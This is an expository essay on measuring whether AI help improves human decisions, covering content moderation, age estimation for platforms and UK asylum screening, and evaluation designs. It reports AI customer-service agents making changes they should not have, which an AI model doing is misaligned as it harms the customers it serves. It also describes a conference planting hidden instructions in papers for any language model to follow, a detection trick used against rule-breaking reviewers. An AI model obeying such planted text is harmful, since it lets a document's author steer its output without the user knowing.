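Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) scored the social network Bluesky's moderation from outside the company in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*. Bluesky uses software to label nudity, gore and self-harm, and people to label rudeness, intolerance and threats. They collected 4,000 posts. Two of the researchers labelled each post independently, with an overall kappa of 0.813, and a third settled most of the disagreements.

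The main result comes from 1,000 randomly chosen posts, 27 of them unsafe according to the answer key. Every post that Bluesky had flagged was unsafe, but it had caught only 12% of the unsafe posts, or about three, for an F1 of 0.22. Measured against the same key, Google's Gemini 3.5 caught 67% of the unsafe posts, though only 55% of the posts it flagged were unsafe, for an F1 of 0.60.

The high kappa is less reassuring for these random posts because it covers all 4,000 posts, including 1,000 from news organisations, universities and similar accounts, on which the annotators agreed completely. The annotators initially disagreed about 31 of the random posts, more than the 27 finally labelled unsafe. Even if they had agreed from the start on all 27, those 31 disagreements would limit kappa for the random posts to about 0.62.

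The researchers based the answer key on their own reading of Bluesky's rules rather than Bluesky's. Bluesky does not publish the instructions its human moderators follow, so the researchers wrote additional rules for difficult cases. They also judged each post without the surrounding conversation, which often determines whether a reply is rude. Of another 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled harmful, the researchers considered 16% safe. Some of these may be Bluesky's mistakes, while others may reflect different rules or missing context. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that judgments from expert moderators would strengthen the benchmark.

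The study compares an AI alone with a deployed system that combines people and software. It has no score for Bluesky's moderators working unaided, so it cannot show whether the combination improved on humans alone.

### What platforms count as an error

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. It does not define an error or specify who should check the decisions, so a published rate means little unless the platform also explains how it measured it.

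Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes one such method, in which people relabel a sample of the content Meta has acted against and Meta reports the share that broke the rules. Two people may check an item, with a third to break ties. Meta does not state whether these people know the original decision or see an AI's output, so their independence is uncertain.

Meta's error rate looks very different depending on the denominator. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) states that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram. Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes* reports precision for the same quarter of above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, so roughly one removal in ten was a mistake. Both can be true because Meta removed less than 1% of all content. Neither figure includes violations that Meta left up, so the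 Pakistani video, which Meta never removed despite 45 flags and a reviewer's decision against it, would not count as an error in either.

Prevalence covers some of what precision leaves out, but it depends on how people label the sample. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose by about half, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes this apparent increase to changes in reviewer training and workflow, which altered how people labelled the sample. Without that explanation, someone comparing the two figures might have concluded that moderation had got worse.

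Meta also announced there that it was introducing more advanced AI for enforcement, and that its next reports would reflect the use of AI to measure prevalence. The next report, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), covers the first half of 2026. Comparing prevalence figures from before and after that change needs care, because a different labeller can change the figure even if users see the same content. If the AI systems used for enforcement and measurement share mistakes, the evaluation will be partly circular.

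### What appeals can reveal

The Digital Services Act also requires platforms to report how many complaints they receive about their decisions and how many they reverse. *Platforms on the hook?* (Vargas Penagos, 2025) describes human involvement under the Act as one of several procedural safeguards. Appeals can protect users in this way without providing a good estimate of how often moderators are wrong.

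Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. Users appeal 40 of the wrongful removals and 90 of the 900 correct ones. Reviewers restore 30 of the 40 wrongly removed posts and mistakenly restore nine of the other 90. The platform has reversed 39 decisions, which is 30% of the appeals and 3.9% of the removals, but the true error rate among removals is 10%.

An AI can also change the number of appeals without changing the number of mistakes. If it writes more persuasive explanations for removals, fewer people may appeal. If the appeal reviewer sees the same AI output as the first reviewer, both may make the same mistake, and the original decision will stand. Under the Act, people who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up, but these complaints don't cover violations that nobody reported.

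Reversals are still worth examining, because a cluster of them under one rule may show that the rule's wording is unclear, especially if reviewers keep giving different reasons. But a reversal by itself shows only that the second decision differed from the first. In the Pakistani case, the specialists overruled the second of the two reviewers.

### Scoring against each person's stable view

A majority vote hides how divided the voters were. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) proposed scoring an AI against each annotator's stable view instead of the majority vote. A stable view is the answer that person would usually give if asked the same question repeatedly. The method estimates how often people contradict themselves and removes that inconsistency before scoring the AI. On one dataset of toxic comments, this lowered the AI's AUC from 0.95 to 0.73.

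As a simplified example, suppose 66% of a large group call a post harassment, and each person contradicts their own stable view 10% of the time. If s is the share of people whose stable view is "harassment", then 0.9s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.66, so s is 70%. An AI that answers "harassment" is 100% correct against the majority vote but agrees with only 70% of people's stable views, which is the most any single answer could achieve.

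The same correction can shrink a gain over human review alone. Suppose people split 70 to 30 on 20 of 100 posts and everyone agrees about the other 80. With an AI's help, reviewers match the majority on 90% of the divided posts, up from 60% when working alone, and do as well as before on the rest. Scored against the majority vote, accuracy rises by six percentage points. But each additional match agrees with 70% of people instead of 30%, so average agreement with individual views rises by only 2.4 points (6 × 0.4), and it would not rise at all if people were evenly divided.

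This method separates carelessness from lasting disagreement, but it does not make the key independent. Schroeder and colleagues found that suggestions can shift a whole crowd's labels, and people who see the same suggestion each time may keep giving the same answer. Someone also has to choose whose views to include. The users most often harassed may be a small minority of the annotators, in which case an average that counts everyone equally will give their views little weight.

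### The case for one consistent reading

Calabrese and colleagues reject this approach for content moderation because a platform has to make one decision about each post. They assume that the policy determines the correct answer, whatever individual annotators think. A good argument for this is that two people who post the same insult should be treated the same, and that users can't follow a rule whose meaning depends on which moderator they get. A moderator who replaces the company's definition of harassment with a personal one has made a mistake, even if many users would agree with that definition.

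Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue that written rules are not enough for moderation, because the same words mean different things in different communities and moderators develop a shared understanding by discussing difficult cases. Handing those cases to a language model could weaken that process, so they want AI only to assist or supplement human deliberation. They do not test this argument experimentally, and it applies most strongly to self-governing communities, like the one on Reddit that rejected Lai and colleagues' AI.

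The Bluesky study provides some evidence that written rules don't always settle which label is right. Majumdar and colleagues took posts that two AI models had labelled differently, and two of the researchers independently judged which model had made the better decision. Their agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.27. When one model called a post rude and the other called it safe, the researchers agreed on the better decision in only 40% of cases. A third person could have settled each disagreement, but the resulting answer key would have implied much more certainty than the judgements behind it justified.

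A platform is entitled to choose one reading of its policy and test whether its reviewers follow it. For this test, an answer key from its policy team is better than an average of users' opinions. The score then measures how well reviewers apply the chosen reading. A platform that calls this score "accuracy" should also disclose how often the people who set the key disagreed.

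## Age checks, where the fact exists but is rarely known

Unlike a policy violation, a person's age is a fact, so researchers can test age checks properly on people whose ages are on record. But platforms and border officers mostly deal with people who have no recorded age.

### Judging faces when the ages are known

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, asked 377 US residents to judge 160 photos of faces each. (DGP stands for data-generating process, here whatever produces the AI's advice.) Half of the people in the photos were over 21 and none was exactly 21. Participants first gave the probability that the person was over 21. They then saw a message from an "AI Assistant", either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their answer. Either answer could determine a $6 bonus, so participants had a reason to take both seriously.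 The experiment produced 60,252 pairs of beliefs from before and after the advice.

If a probability above 50% counts as "over 21", participants were right 61.8% of the time before seeing the AI's advice and 66.2% after. The 4.4-point gain still left them about ten points below the AI, which was right 76.3% of the time on its own. Only 6.6% of participants ended up more accurate than the AI. No group reconsidered its answers without advice, so some of the gain could have come from taking a second look. That effect is probably small, because confident participants hardly changed their answers when the AI agreed with them.

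Participants left their belief unchanged in 78.6% of cases. How far they moved in the others depended on how sure they had been.

| Belief that the person was over 21 | AI's message | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or lower | Over 21 | up 29 points |
| Just below 50% | Over 21 | up 8 points |
| Just above 50% | Under 21 | down 8 points |
| 90% or higher | Under 21 | down 20 points |
| 90% or higher | Over 21 | less than 1 point |

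This is nearly the opposite of what the usual rule for combining evidence implies. The AI answered "Over 21" for 82.5% of people over 21 and 30% of those under 21, so that answer is 2.75 times as likely for someone over 21. A participant who treated the answer as separate evidence should have raised an estimate of 2.5% to about 7%, and one of 45% to about 69%. Participants who started at 10% or lower actually moved from an average of 2.5% to 32%, and those who started just below 50% moved much less than the rule implies.

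The big jumps may have been sensible, since people who feel certain about a stranger's age are often wrong. But they seldom led to a right answer. The rule that best fitted the averages after an "Over 21" message was

new belief = 0.59 × old belief + 0.41 × 68%

for anyone whose old belief was below 68%, with no change for anyone above that. Under this rule, a participant switches from "under 21" to "over 21" only if the old belief was already above about 37%. Somebody who is confidently wrong moves a long way and stays on the wrong side of 50%. The rule describes average behaviour, and individuals varied a lot. About 8% of the participants never changed an answer.

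Kovach and colleagues also told half of the participants how often the AI was right, both overall and for each age group. This made no detectable difference to their final accuracy. Afterwards, these participants guessed on average that the AI had been right 68% of the time, while those who hadn't been told guessed 67%.

The model may have learned from some of the photos used in the test, because the Zurich researchers who built it also compiled the collection those photos came from. It might be less accurate on unfamiliar faces, and following it would then help less.

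### What Meta would have to disclose

Meta's claim of May 2026, that AI-driven review of accounts reported as underage was more accurate than human review alone, came without an accuracy figure, a sample size or a description of the answer key. To check it, a reader would need to know:

- how Meta established the account holders' ages, and whether the people who did so had seen the AI's output;
- whether the test covered a random sample of reported accounts, including those that reviewers left open;
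- whether "AI-driven review" means that the AI decides alone or that a person decides with its help, and whether the human-only reviewers had the same information and time;
- how many children each arrangement missed and how many older users it wrongly removed;
- how large the difference was, and how much of it could be chance.

Counting missed children separately from wrongly removed users matters because, as with the knee X-rays, giving every case the same answer can produce a high accuracy score.

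Meta states that its models apply "consistent evaluation criteria to every report". Consistency is valuable because two children with similar profiles should get the same decision, but it could also inflate the AI's score. If Meta's staff made the answer key by applying the same written criteria, the AI would score well by following them more consistently than tired reviewers do, even where the criteria are a poor guide to age. For example, a rule that treats any mention of sixth grade as a sign of a child would also flag some teachers.

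Proof of age makes a better answer key, depending on what counts as proof. When users try to change their birthday from under 18 to over 18, Meta accepts either an identity document or a face scan by the company Yoti. It does not specify what it accepts from people it suspects of being under 13. If a face scan counted, one AI's estimate would become the answer key for another. Yoti puts its average error for children aged 6 to 12 at 1.2 years, according to POST, the office that briefs the UK Parliament on science. POST also quotes a warning in a 2026 government study that errors of this size could make a 12-year-old pass for 14.

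In July 2026 Meta added a correction to its announcement, explaining that the AI does not use biometric data but looks for general visual patterns suggesting that a photo contains someone underage. But a photo of a child's birthday party may come from a parent's account.

### When the detector and the answer key use the same clue

The only detailed account of how Meta has tested a model of this kind is from June 2022, when Meta described its "adult classifier", which sorted users into teenagers (13 to 17) and adults. To build the test set, teams looked at items that Meta considered strong signals of age, such as birthday posts with identifying details removed, and labelled each as coming from a teenager or an adult.

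This was a reasonable design for that model. According to Meta, the classifier learned from signals such as when a person opened the account and how they interacted with other profiles and content. The labels came mainly from other information, so a model that matched them was probably detecting a real difference in age.

The 2026 detector, however, also looks for birthday celebrations. Testing it on accounts that people had labelled from birthday posts would overstate its accuracy in two ways. First, the labeller and the detector can make the same mistake. If a woman posts "12 again!" on her 40th birthday, both may take her for a child, and the evaluator will count the detector's error as a correct decision.

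The choice of accounts can also bias the result. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 accounts contain a birthday post and 800 do not. Human reviewers get 90% of the first group right and 75% of the second, and the AI gets 95% and 70%. Over all 1,000 accounts, the human reviewers are right 78% of the time and the AI 75%. An evaluator who can label only the 200 accounts with birthday posts will find the AI five points better, even if every label is correct, although the AI is three points worse overall.

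Meta wrote in 2022 that it had a framework for keeping the test set representative of its users, but did not explain how the framework worked. It is also unclear whether the 2026 claim relies on that test set. The earlier model classified users as under or over 18, while the later claim concerns a limit of 13 and accounts that other users have reported, so Meta may well have built a new test set, perhaps from identity documents.

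TikTok also uses software to flag accounts that may belong to children under 13, and moderators then decide whether to remove those accounts. This is screening with human confirmation, so the moderators do not see the children the software misses. The share of flags they uphold would be a poor measure of accuracy, because they know the software has flagged each account and the share depends partly on how readily they defer to it.

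### Two officers and a face at the border

Platforms can at least ask for a document, but many people who reach the UK in small boats have none. Immigration officers have to decide on the spot whether to treat someone who claims to be 16 as a child. Lighthouse Reports' *Asylum by Algorithm* describes how children they mistake for adults may end up in detention or sharing a bedroom with adult strangers. The opposite mistake may put an adult in a school or a children's home.

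The Home Office's *Facial age estimation* (2026) sets out the current rule, which favours the person claiming to be a child. If that person has no documents, officials treat them as an adult only if two officers independently conclude that the person's appearance and demeanour "very strongly suggest" that they are "significantly over 18". If the officers still have doubts, the person goes to a local authority as a child, and social workers usually carry out a longer assessment. Inspectors found that officers largely decide for themselves what "significantly" means, often under pressure to process arrivals quickly, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Home Office should engage and communicate better with local authorities on numbers*.

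The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, plans to start giving these officers AI estimates of people's ages from photographs in 2027. Officers would use an estimate only when they doubt a claimed age, and they would still make the decision. The minister responsible had hoped to integrate the system during 2026, subject to testing, according to her statement in Parallel Parliament's *Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration Report* (2025).

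The estimate could weaken the two-officer rule even if it left each officer as accurate as before. Suppose that each officer has a 20% chance of wrongly judging a certain kind of 17-year-old to be significantly over 18. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong 4% of the time. Now suppose that both see the same estimate, which is too high for half of these children. After a high estimate each officer is wrong 35% of the time, and after a low one 5%. Each is still wrong 20% of the time on average, but both are wrong together in

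(0.35² + 0.05²) / 2 = 6.25%

of cases, an increase of more than half. Real officers already share some errors because they look at the same face, and a good enough estimate would make each of them more accurate. But whether the rule still works as a double check depends on whether each officer records a judgement before seeing the estimate. The Home Office's guide does not cover this.

### How often the first decision is overturned

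Officers seem to make many mistakes, so the case for helping them is strong. The Home Office's *How many people have their age assessed?* (2026) covers 1,885 people whose first assessment, in the second half of 2025, found them to be adults. Most first assessments are officers' decisions on arrival. By April 2026, later assessments had found 326 of the 1,885, or 17%, to be children.

| Status in April 2026 | People |
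|---|---|
| No later assessment | 936 |
| Later assessment still pending | 377 |
| Later assessment found a child | 326 |
| The rest, apparently confirmed as adults | 246 |

The 17% figure counts everyone without a second decision as an adult. Of the 572 people who had one, 57% turned out to be children. If the same share of people with pending cases turn out to be children, the overall figure will rise to about 29%. This is partial verification again, so both 17% and 57% are hard to interpret. Adults have less reason to ask for another assessment, so 57% is probably too high for the whole group. Some children may not know that they can ask, so 17% is probably too low.

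*Classified Before Heard* (Jha, 2026) cites an even higher figure from the inspectors, who examined 100 initial decisions from 2023–24. Local authorities later decided the ages of 29 people whom the Home Office had treated as adults, and found that 22 of them (76%) were children. This figure again covers only people whose cases reached a local authority.

The second assessment is a better answer key than the first decision, but it can still be wrong. Social workers can consider a person's schooling, family history and way of interacting over several weeks, but the Home Office tells its staff in *Assessing age* (2026) that no technique or combination of techniques is likely to establish an age precisely. Some of the 326 may be adults who persuaded a social worker that they were children. The Home Office's commentary gives no figure for the opposite mistake, adults whom the first assessment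 took for children, though its ministers often cite that mistake as a reason for the new technology.

If the file sent to the local authority includes the AI's estimate, the second assessment will also no longer be independent of that estimate. A social worker who reads "estimated age 22" may be less likely to overturn the officers' decision. A fall in overturned decisions would then look like an improvement even if the officers were no more accurate. This is the same incorporation bias that affects studies of medical tests.

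### Testing the algorithm on people with documents

The evidence so far is about the software alone. Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology* describes a leaked April 2025 Home Office report on tests of seven algorithms. The 2.5 million test images were mainly photos from visa and residence permit applications, which generally come with a passport. A smaller number showed asylum seekers, including about 500 people photographed when officials first met them.

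The algorithm that did best overall still tended to overestimate teenagers' ages, and on average it estimated 17-year-olds to be over 18. Its average error for men and boys from sub-Saharan Africa was twice that for other groups, and for girls under 18 from the region it was 4.6 years. People from sub-Saharan Africa were the largest group whose ages officials questioned in 2025. Lighthouse Reports could not tell whether this algorithm came from Cognitec, the German company that won the contract in 2026.

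Photos from first encounters were "routinely worse" than later photos of the same people. The Home Office's testers could not tell whether the poor estimates came from the photos or from the effects of the journey on people's faces. It is also unclear from the account of the leak how the testers knew the asylum seekers' ages. Officials update Home Office records after each age assessment. If the testers used the birth dates in those records, some of the dates would have come from earlier assessments, and an algorithm could score well by repeating officers' mistakes.

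The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known public tests of age-estimation software, using about 11 million photos from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. The Home Office's guide cites an average error of about 2.5 years for the top systems between the ages of 16 and 18. If the errors followed a bell curve centred on the true age, their standard deviation would be about 3.1 years, and the systems would estimate roughly 32% of people aged sixteen and a half to be 18 or over.

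Raising the threshold protects more minors but also puts more adults below it. With the same bell curve, only about 8% of people aged sixteen and a half would get an estimate of 21 or over, but 68% of people aged nineteen and a half would get one below 21. Shops can use such a margin because a customer who looks too young can show a driving licence, but an asylum seeker without papers has no document to show.

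Cognitec's algorithm did worse than this on poor photos. Lighthouse Reports analysed NIST's results for the version Cognitec submitted in April 2026 and found that it put more than two-thirds of 16-year-olds at 18 or over on photos from the US border, and over a third on well-lit photos from immigration offices. (Jha attributes the two-thirds figure to the leaked report, but it comes from the NIST data.) Across all of NIST's photo sets, the algorithm put more than half of 16-year-olds from West Africa at 18 or over, compared with less than a quarter of those from Eastern Europe.

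A higher threshold reduces these errors for everyone but widens the relative gap between groups. With a threshold of 18, a West African 16-year-old is more than twice as likely as an Eastern European one to be classed as an adult. With a threshold of 24, the West African is more than ten times as likely. Cognitec replied that every algorithm NIST tests shows such differences, that its own are small compared with those of similarly accurate software, and that it is working to reduce them.

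The ages in NIST's tests are far more reliable than any available when people arrive on a beach in Kent, so the tests are a good way to compare algorithms. They are less useful for predicting performance at the UK border. Singal (2026) explains in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* that rankings change with the age range, the people in the photos, the image resolution and the threshold. NIST also publishes Cognitec's error rates only for 16- and 25-year-olds, so it gives no direct figure for adults aged 18 to 20, whom officers are most likely to mistake for children.

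### Testing officers with the algorithm

The Home Office argues that officers already make these decisions with very little information, and that more information can only help them, as long as they remain free to disregard it. The scan takes seconds, costs much less than an X-ray or an MRI, and requires no medical procedure. Officers can "test their judgement" against an estimate with known limits.

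All of this depends on how officers respond. The chest X-ray experiment showed that extra information can make an expert's decisions worse, even when the expert is free to ignore it. In the face-age experiment, telling people how often the AI was right did not improve their final answers, so knowing an estimate's limits may not help officers much either. Those participants were untrained and had only a photo, so immigration officers may behave differently. Nothing in the published material shows that anyone has tested officers, and Lighthouse Reports' account of the leaked report describes only tests of algorithms.

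Critics have mostly attacked the algorithm. Human Rights Watch's *The UK's Discriminatory AI Experiment on Child Refugees* (2026) argues for scrapping a system that was less accurate for Africans in the government's own tests. Anna Bacciarelli, also of Human Rights Watch, told Lighthouse Reports that keeping a person in charge offered little reassurance, because automation bias would lead officers to trust the computer over themselves. Tim Cole, a medical statistician who sat on the government's scientific committee on age assessment until ministers disbanded it, said its members would have been "quite damning" about the plan.

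The alarming error rates they cite do not show that officers would do worse with the algorithm than without it. An algorithm that judges a third of 16-year-olds to be 18 or over might still reduce the errors of officers who would have mistaken even more of them for adults. Nobody has published a comparable error rate for officers looking at people of known age. In the face-age experiment, participants ignored much of the AI's good advice, which suggests that too little trust is a risk as well as blind trust. The Home Office has no better evidence for its belief that officers would improve with the algorithm.

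A more specific objection is that the algorithm's estimate may add no new evidence. According to Biometric Update's *From phrenology to performance data, UK immigration age estimation debate intensifies*, a spokesperson for the Refugee and Migrant Children's Consortium pointed out that trauma can change a person's appearance. Suppose a boy of 16 looks 22 after months of hunger and sleeping outdoors. He will look 22 to both officers and probably to the algorithm, since all three are judging the same face. The officers may then mistake its agreement for independent confirmation and stop doubting themselves. The radiologists who counted the same shadow twice made this mistake. The Home Office promises that the technology will give front-line staff "greater confidence", which would be harmful in a case like this.

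The effect would also depend on which way the estimate could change a decision. If officers could use it only as a reason not to treat someone as an adult, even an inaccurate estimate could not directly cause a child to be recorded as an adult. But more adults would enter the children's system, and officers might become less careful if they expected the software to catch their mistakes. The Home Office has not proposed such a limit. It describes the estimate as one more piece of information, which officers could use in either direction.

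Jha mainly objects that a misleading estimate would do harm before anyone with more time or expertise had looked at the case. The initial decision needs no social worker and carries no right of appeal, so a child who wants to challenge it in court has to seek a judicial review. The Supreme Court upheld the existing policy in 2021, reasoning that people can challenge individual errors, but according to official figures, about half of those first judged to be adults had no second assessment on record by April 2026.

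The Home Office told Lighthouse Reports that it had commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, to independently review the reports on its tests and trials. Neither trial results nor the review appeared to have been published by early November 2026. In October, the campaign group Foxglove complained in *Email Shabana Mahmood* that the Home Secretary was also refusing to release the official assessments of the plan's likely effects.

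To test whether the algorithm's estimate improves decisions, officers would have to judge some people with the estimate and comparable people without it, and evaluators would need to know those people's true ages. Measuring the algorithm's accuracy alone would not answer this question. Some true ages could come from arrivals whose passports turn up later, or from volunteers of known age whom officers assess without knowing they are volunteers. But people with passports may have had easier journeys and better-recorded births than people without them, and volunteers would not have crossed the Channel in a small boat. For everyone else, the best available standard is a full assessment by social workers who have seen neither the estimate nor the officers' decision. These assessments would have to cover a random sample of the people whom officers judged to be adults, including people who never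 asked to be assessed.

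## Study designs and statistics for disputed answers

Trials of immigration officers, moderators and radiologists would need much the same design. Suppose a platform wants to know whether its AI helps reviewers decide if reported accounts belong to children under 13. It takes 1,000 accounts and randomly divides its reviewers into two groups. One group reviews the first 500 accounts with the AI's output and the rest without it, and the other group does the reverse. Each account gets an assisted and an unassisted decision from two different people, so no reviewer can remember an account from an earlier reading. Each reviewer also works both with and without the AI, so the better reviewers can't all end up on one side of the comparison.

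The AI should also decide all 1,000 accounts alone, using a threshold the platform fixed beforehand. This costs almost nothing and makes it possible to test for complementarity, which means that human and AI review together beats either one alone.

Assisted reviewers should record one decision before seeing the AI's output and another afterwards, so that the study can measure how much they defer to it. But committing to an answer first may make people more stubborn or more careful. A platform that plans to show the output immediately therefore also needs a study group that sees it immediately.

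### What the alternative would have been

People who revise a decision after seeing the AI's output have also had a second look at the case, as in the face-age experiment. The comparison is fairer if unassisted reviewers also reconsider their decisions and have the same total time.

If the money for the AI could pay for more reviewers instead, the fair comparator is a second person. Suppose that people are right 80% of the time and make independent errors. Two people judge each account, and a third decides when they disagree. They are right with probability

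h³ + 3h²(1 − h) = 0.512 + 0.384,

or about 90%, and use an average of 2.3 people per account. A reviewer with an AI who gets 85% right beats one person alone and loses to this arrangement, though at a much lower cost. Real reviewers tend to get the same cases wrong, so additional people would help less than this. MASAI set a standard of this kind by comparing AI-supported screening with double reading.

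### When the human-only group uses AI anyway

Comparisons with unassisted people assume that those people received no help. An experiment at ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference, shows how hard this has become to ensure. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied two policies for reviewers. The conservative policy banned language models entirely, while the permissive one allowed reviewers to use them to understand papers and polish their writing, but not to judge the work.

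The researchers randomly assigned 1,920 reviewers who had accepted either policy, then compared reviews of the 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each group. Average scores differed by only 0.002 on a six-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.067 to 0.071).

Similar results under the two policies would not show that AI makes no difference to reviewers' judgement, because some reviewers broke the conservative policy's ban on language models. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 165 of the 732 respondents under that policy (22.5%) admitted using one, compared with 91.5% under the permissive policy. The survey excluded anyone the conference had caught breaking the ban. Software that detects AI-written text classified only 48.2% of a sample of reviews from the randomly assigned conservative group as human-written, compared with 35.4% from the permissive group.

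Contamination of this kind shrinks the measured effect. If using AI has the same effect on everyone, then

measured effect = (share using AI in the assisted group − share using AI in the control group) × effect of using AI.

At the survey's rates, a true gain of five points would appear as about 3.5 points. If the detector's figures are right, the groups differed in AI use by only 13 percentage points, and the same gain would appear as 0.6 points. These estimates are too far apart for anyone to correct for contamination. The survey figure is probably too low for the randomised group because it includes reviewers who had asked for the ban, whose reviews the detector more often classified as human-written.

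Kim and colleagues therefore present their results as the effects of assigning a policy rather than of using AI. They note that the policy did change behaviour, so noncompliance alone can't explain the lack of an effect. The experiment also had no answer key for the papers, and average scores can stay the same while individual judgements get better or worse.

The conference had tried to catch violators by hiding instructions in the papers that told any language model reading them to include two unusual phrases in its output. This flagged about 1.5% of roughly 53,000 reviews under the conservative policy, because it could catch only reviewers who gave the file to a model and kept the phrases in their review.

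Removing known violators from the analysis would leave too many people with time to spare in the control group, since reviewers who broke the rules often blamed their workload. Evaluators should instead analyze everyone in their randomly assigned group and measure AI use in both groups. A platform can measure AI use more easily than a conference because its moderators work in its own software and it can block or log other tools.

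### An independent key in practice

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) provides a well-documented example of blind labelling. In the study, AI customer-service agents handled 2,160 simulated requests to an airline and a shop, and could change bookings and orders. Im wanted to know which automated evaluators could identify whether an agent had acted correctly. One evaluator was a language model that read the transcript and gave a verdict.

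Two people independently labelled 120 of the episodes. They saw the company's policy, the customer's situation, the full conversation and the changes the agent had made. They did not see which model had run the agent, which safeguards were on, what any evaluator had concluded or what the benchmark gave as the right outcome.

Im chose the 120 episodes partly by how the evaluators had disagreed, then weighted each one by the number of similar episodes it represented. If a study labels one in five contested cases and one in 40 uncontested ones, each labelled contested case counts as five and each labelled uncontested case as 40. The labellers can then spend most of their time on contested cases without ignoring mistakes that all the evaluators share.

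The labellers answered three questions about each episode. Their initial kappa was 0.69 on whether the agent handled the request correctly and 0.48 on whether it was right to change the data or leave it alone. They agreed in 65% of episodes on whether the agent followed the policy. They then met to clarify that criterion and answered the policy question again separately. Agreement rose to 74%, but kappa was still only 0.31, because both now answered "compliant" more often and so agreed more often by chance.

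The labellers disagreed on at least one question in 62 of the 120 episodes. They resolved these disagreements together, wrote down a reason for each decision and kept the original labels, so readers can see which parts of the answer key were in doubt. In 11 episodes, the labellers confirmed that the agent had made a change it should not have, and the language-model judge had passed all 11. The key supports this finding well because records show whether an agent cancelled a booking. It is a weaker guide to policy compliance, where answering "compliant" every time would have matched the labels slightly better than any of the four main evaluators did.

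The two labellers were Im and a colleague, so blinding could not remove all of their expectations. The final key also has no category for indeterminate cases, although more than half the episodes had caused some disagreement.

### Judging only the decisions that differ

Labelling all 1,000 accounts in the platform's trial would take an expert panel a long time, and most of the work would be unnecessary. If the assisted and the unassisted reviewer both close an account, they are both right or both wrong, so the account doesn't affect the gain. If one closes it and the other leaves it open, exactly one of them is right. The true gain is therefore

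(cases where only the assisted decision is right − cases where only the unassisted decision is right) / all cases.

Suppose the assisted and unassisted decisions differ on 80 of the 1,000 accounts. Even before anyone judges those 80, accuracy can't have changed by more than eight percentage points in either direction. A panel then judges them without seeing the AI's output or the reviewers' decisions. Of the 50 it settles, the assisted decision was right on 32 and the unassisted decision on 18. The other 30 remain indeterminate.

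| Assumption about the 30 indeterminate accounts | Net right decisions gained | Gain over humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| The unassisted decision was right on all 30 | 32 − 48 = −16 | −1.6 points |
| They favour neither side | 32 − 18 = +14 | +1.4 points |
| The assisted decision was right on all 30 | 62 − 18 = +44 | +4.4 points |

Each account holder has an actual age, so one of the two decisions was right even if the panel can't tell which. The platform can claim only that the gain on these accounts was between −1.6 and +4.4 points. It could be sure that the AI helped on them only if the AI's lead among the settled accounts were larger than the number left unsettled, and here the lead is 14. Chance adds uncertainty about future accounts. If the AI made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 32 to 18 would occur about 6% of the time.

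The bounds mean something different for policy violations. If the 30 cases were sarcastic posts that the policy doesn't settle, neither reviewer would have made a mistake. A gain of 1.4 points would then be a reasonable figure, as long as the platform also reported the 30 unsettled cases.

Discrepant resolution also sends only some cases to a panel, but it misses mistakes that a reviewer shares with the answer key. Sending the panel the cases where the two reviewers' decisions differ leaves out only cases that cannot affect the gain.

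The panel should also judge some accounts on which the reviewers agreed, mixed in with the 80, so that it can't assume every case is contested. If the platform chooses these at random, it can also use them to estimate overall accuracy, because the 80 accounts alone don't show whether reviewers were right on 95% or 60% of the other 920. To compare the assisted reviewers with the AI alone, the panel must also judge the accounts on which those two differed.

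Some of the 80 decisions would have differed even without AI, because two people often disagree. If reviewers were randomly assigned to see the AI's output or not, this disagreement makes the result less precise but does not favour either group. With several reviewers per account, the evaluator can instead compare the share of each group that decides correctly. If six out of ten assisted reviewers and four out of ten unassisted ones correctly close an account, that account adds 0.2 to the net number of right decisions.

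All this requires both groups to decide the same cases. In MASAI, radiologists read each woman's scan either with AI or without it, but not both, so the researchers had to compare the cancers diagnosed later.

### When an AI settles the disagreements

If a platform gives the 80 accounts to another AI instead of a panel, that AI needs blinding too. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) used 441 marketing messages that people had sorted into three classes of compliance. An older model had misclassified 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it judged the messages without seeing the older model's label, but only 11.3% when the prompt included the wrong label as an earlier result.

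The researchers made up a wrong label for each of the 219 messages that the older model had classified correctly, and presented it as the earlier result. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these messages correctly without an earlier label, and it switched to the wrong label on 17 of those 167 (10.2%).

Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore earlier results worked fairly well on these messages, preventing the overall loss of accuracy. It did not work when GPT-4.1 scored a written summary out of five. A made-up low score from an earlier attempt reduced the new score by 0.43 points without the instruction and by 0.46 with it. Asking the model to reason step by step increased the reduction to 0.63. Kapetanovic and colleagues conclude that the direct safeguard is to leave the earlier verdict out. Newer models may be less susceptible than GPT-4.1, but leaving the verdict out has no downside.

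Blinding doesn't help if the adjudicator makes the same mistakes as the AI under test. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both accept a share of

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

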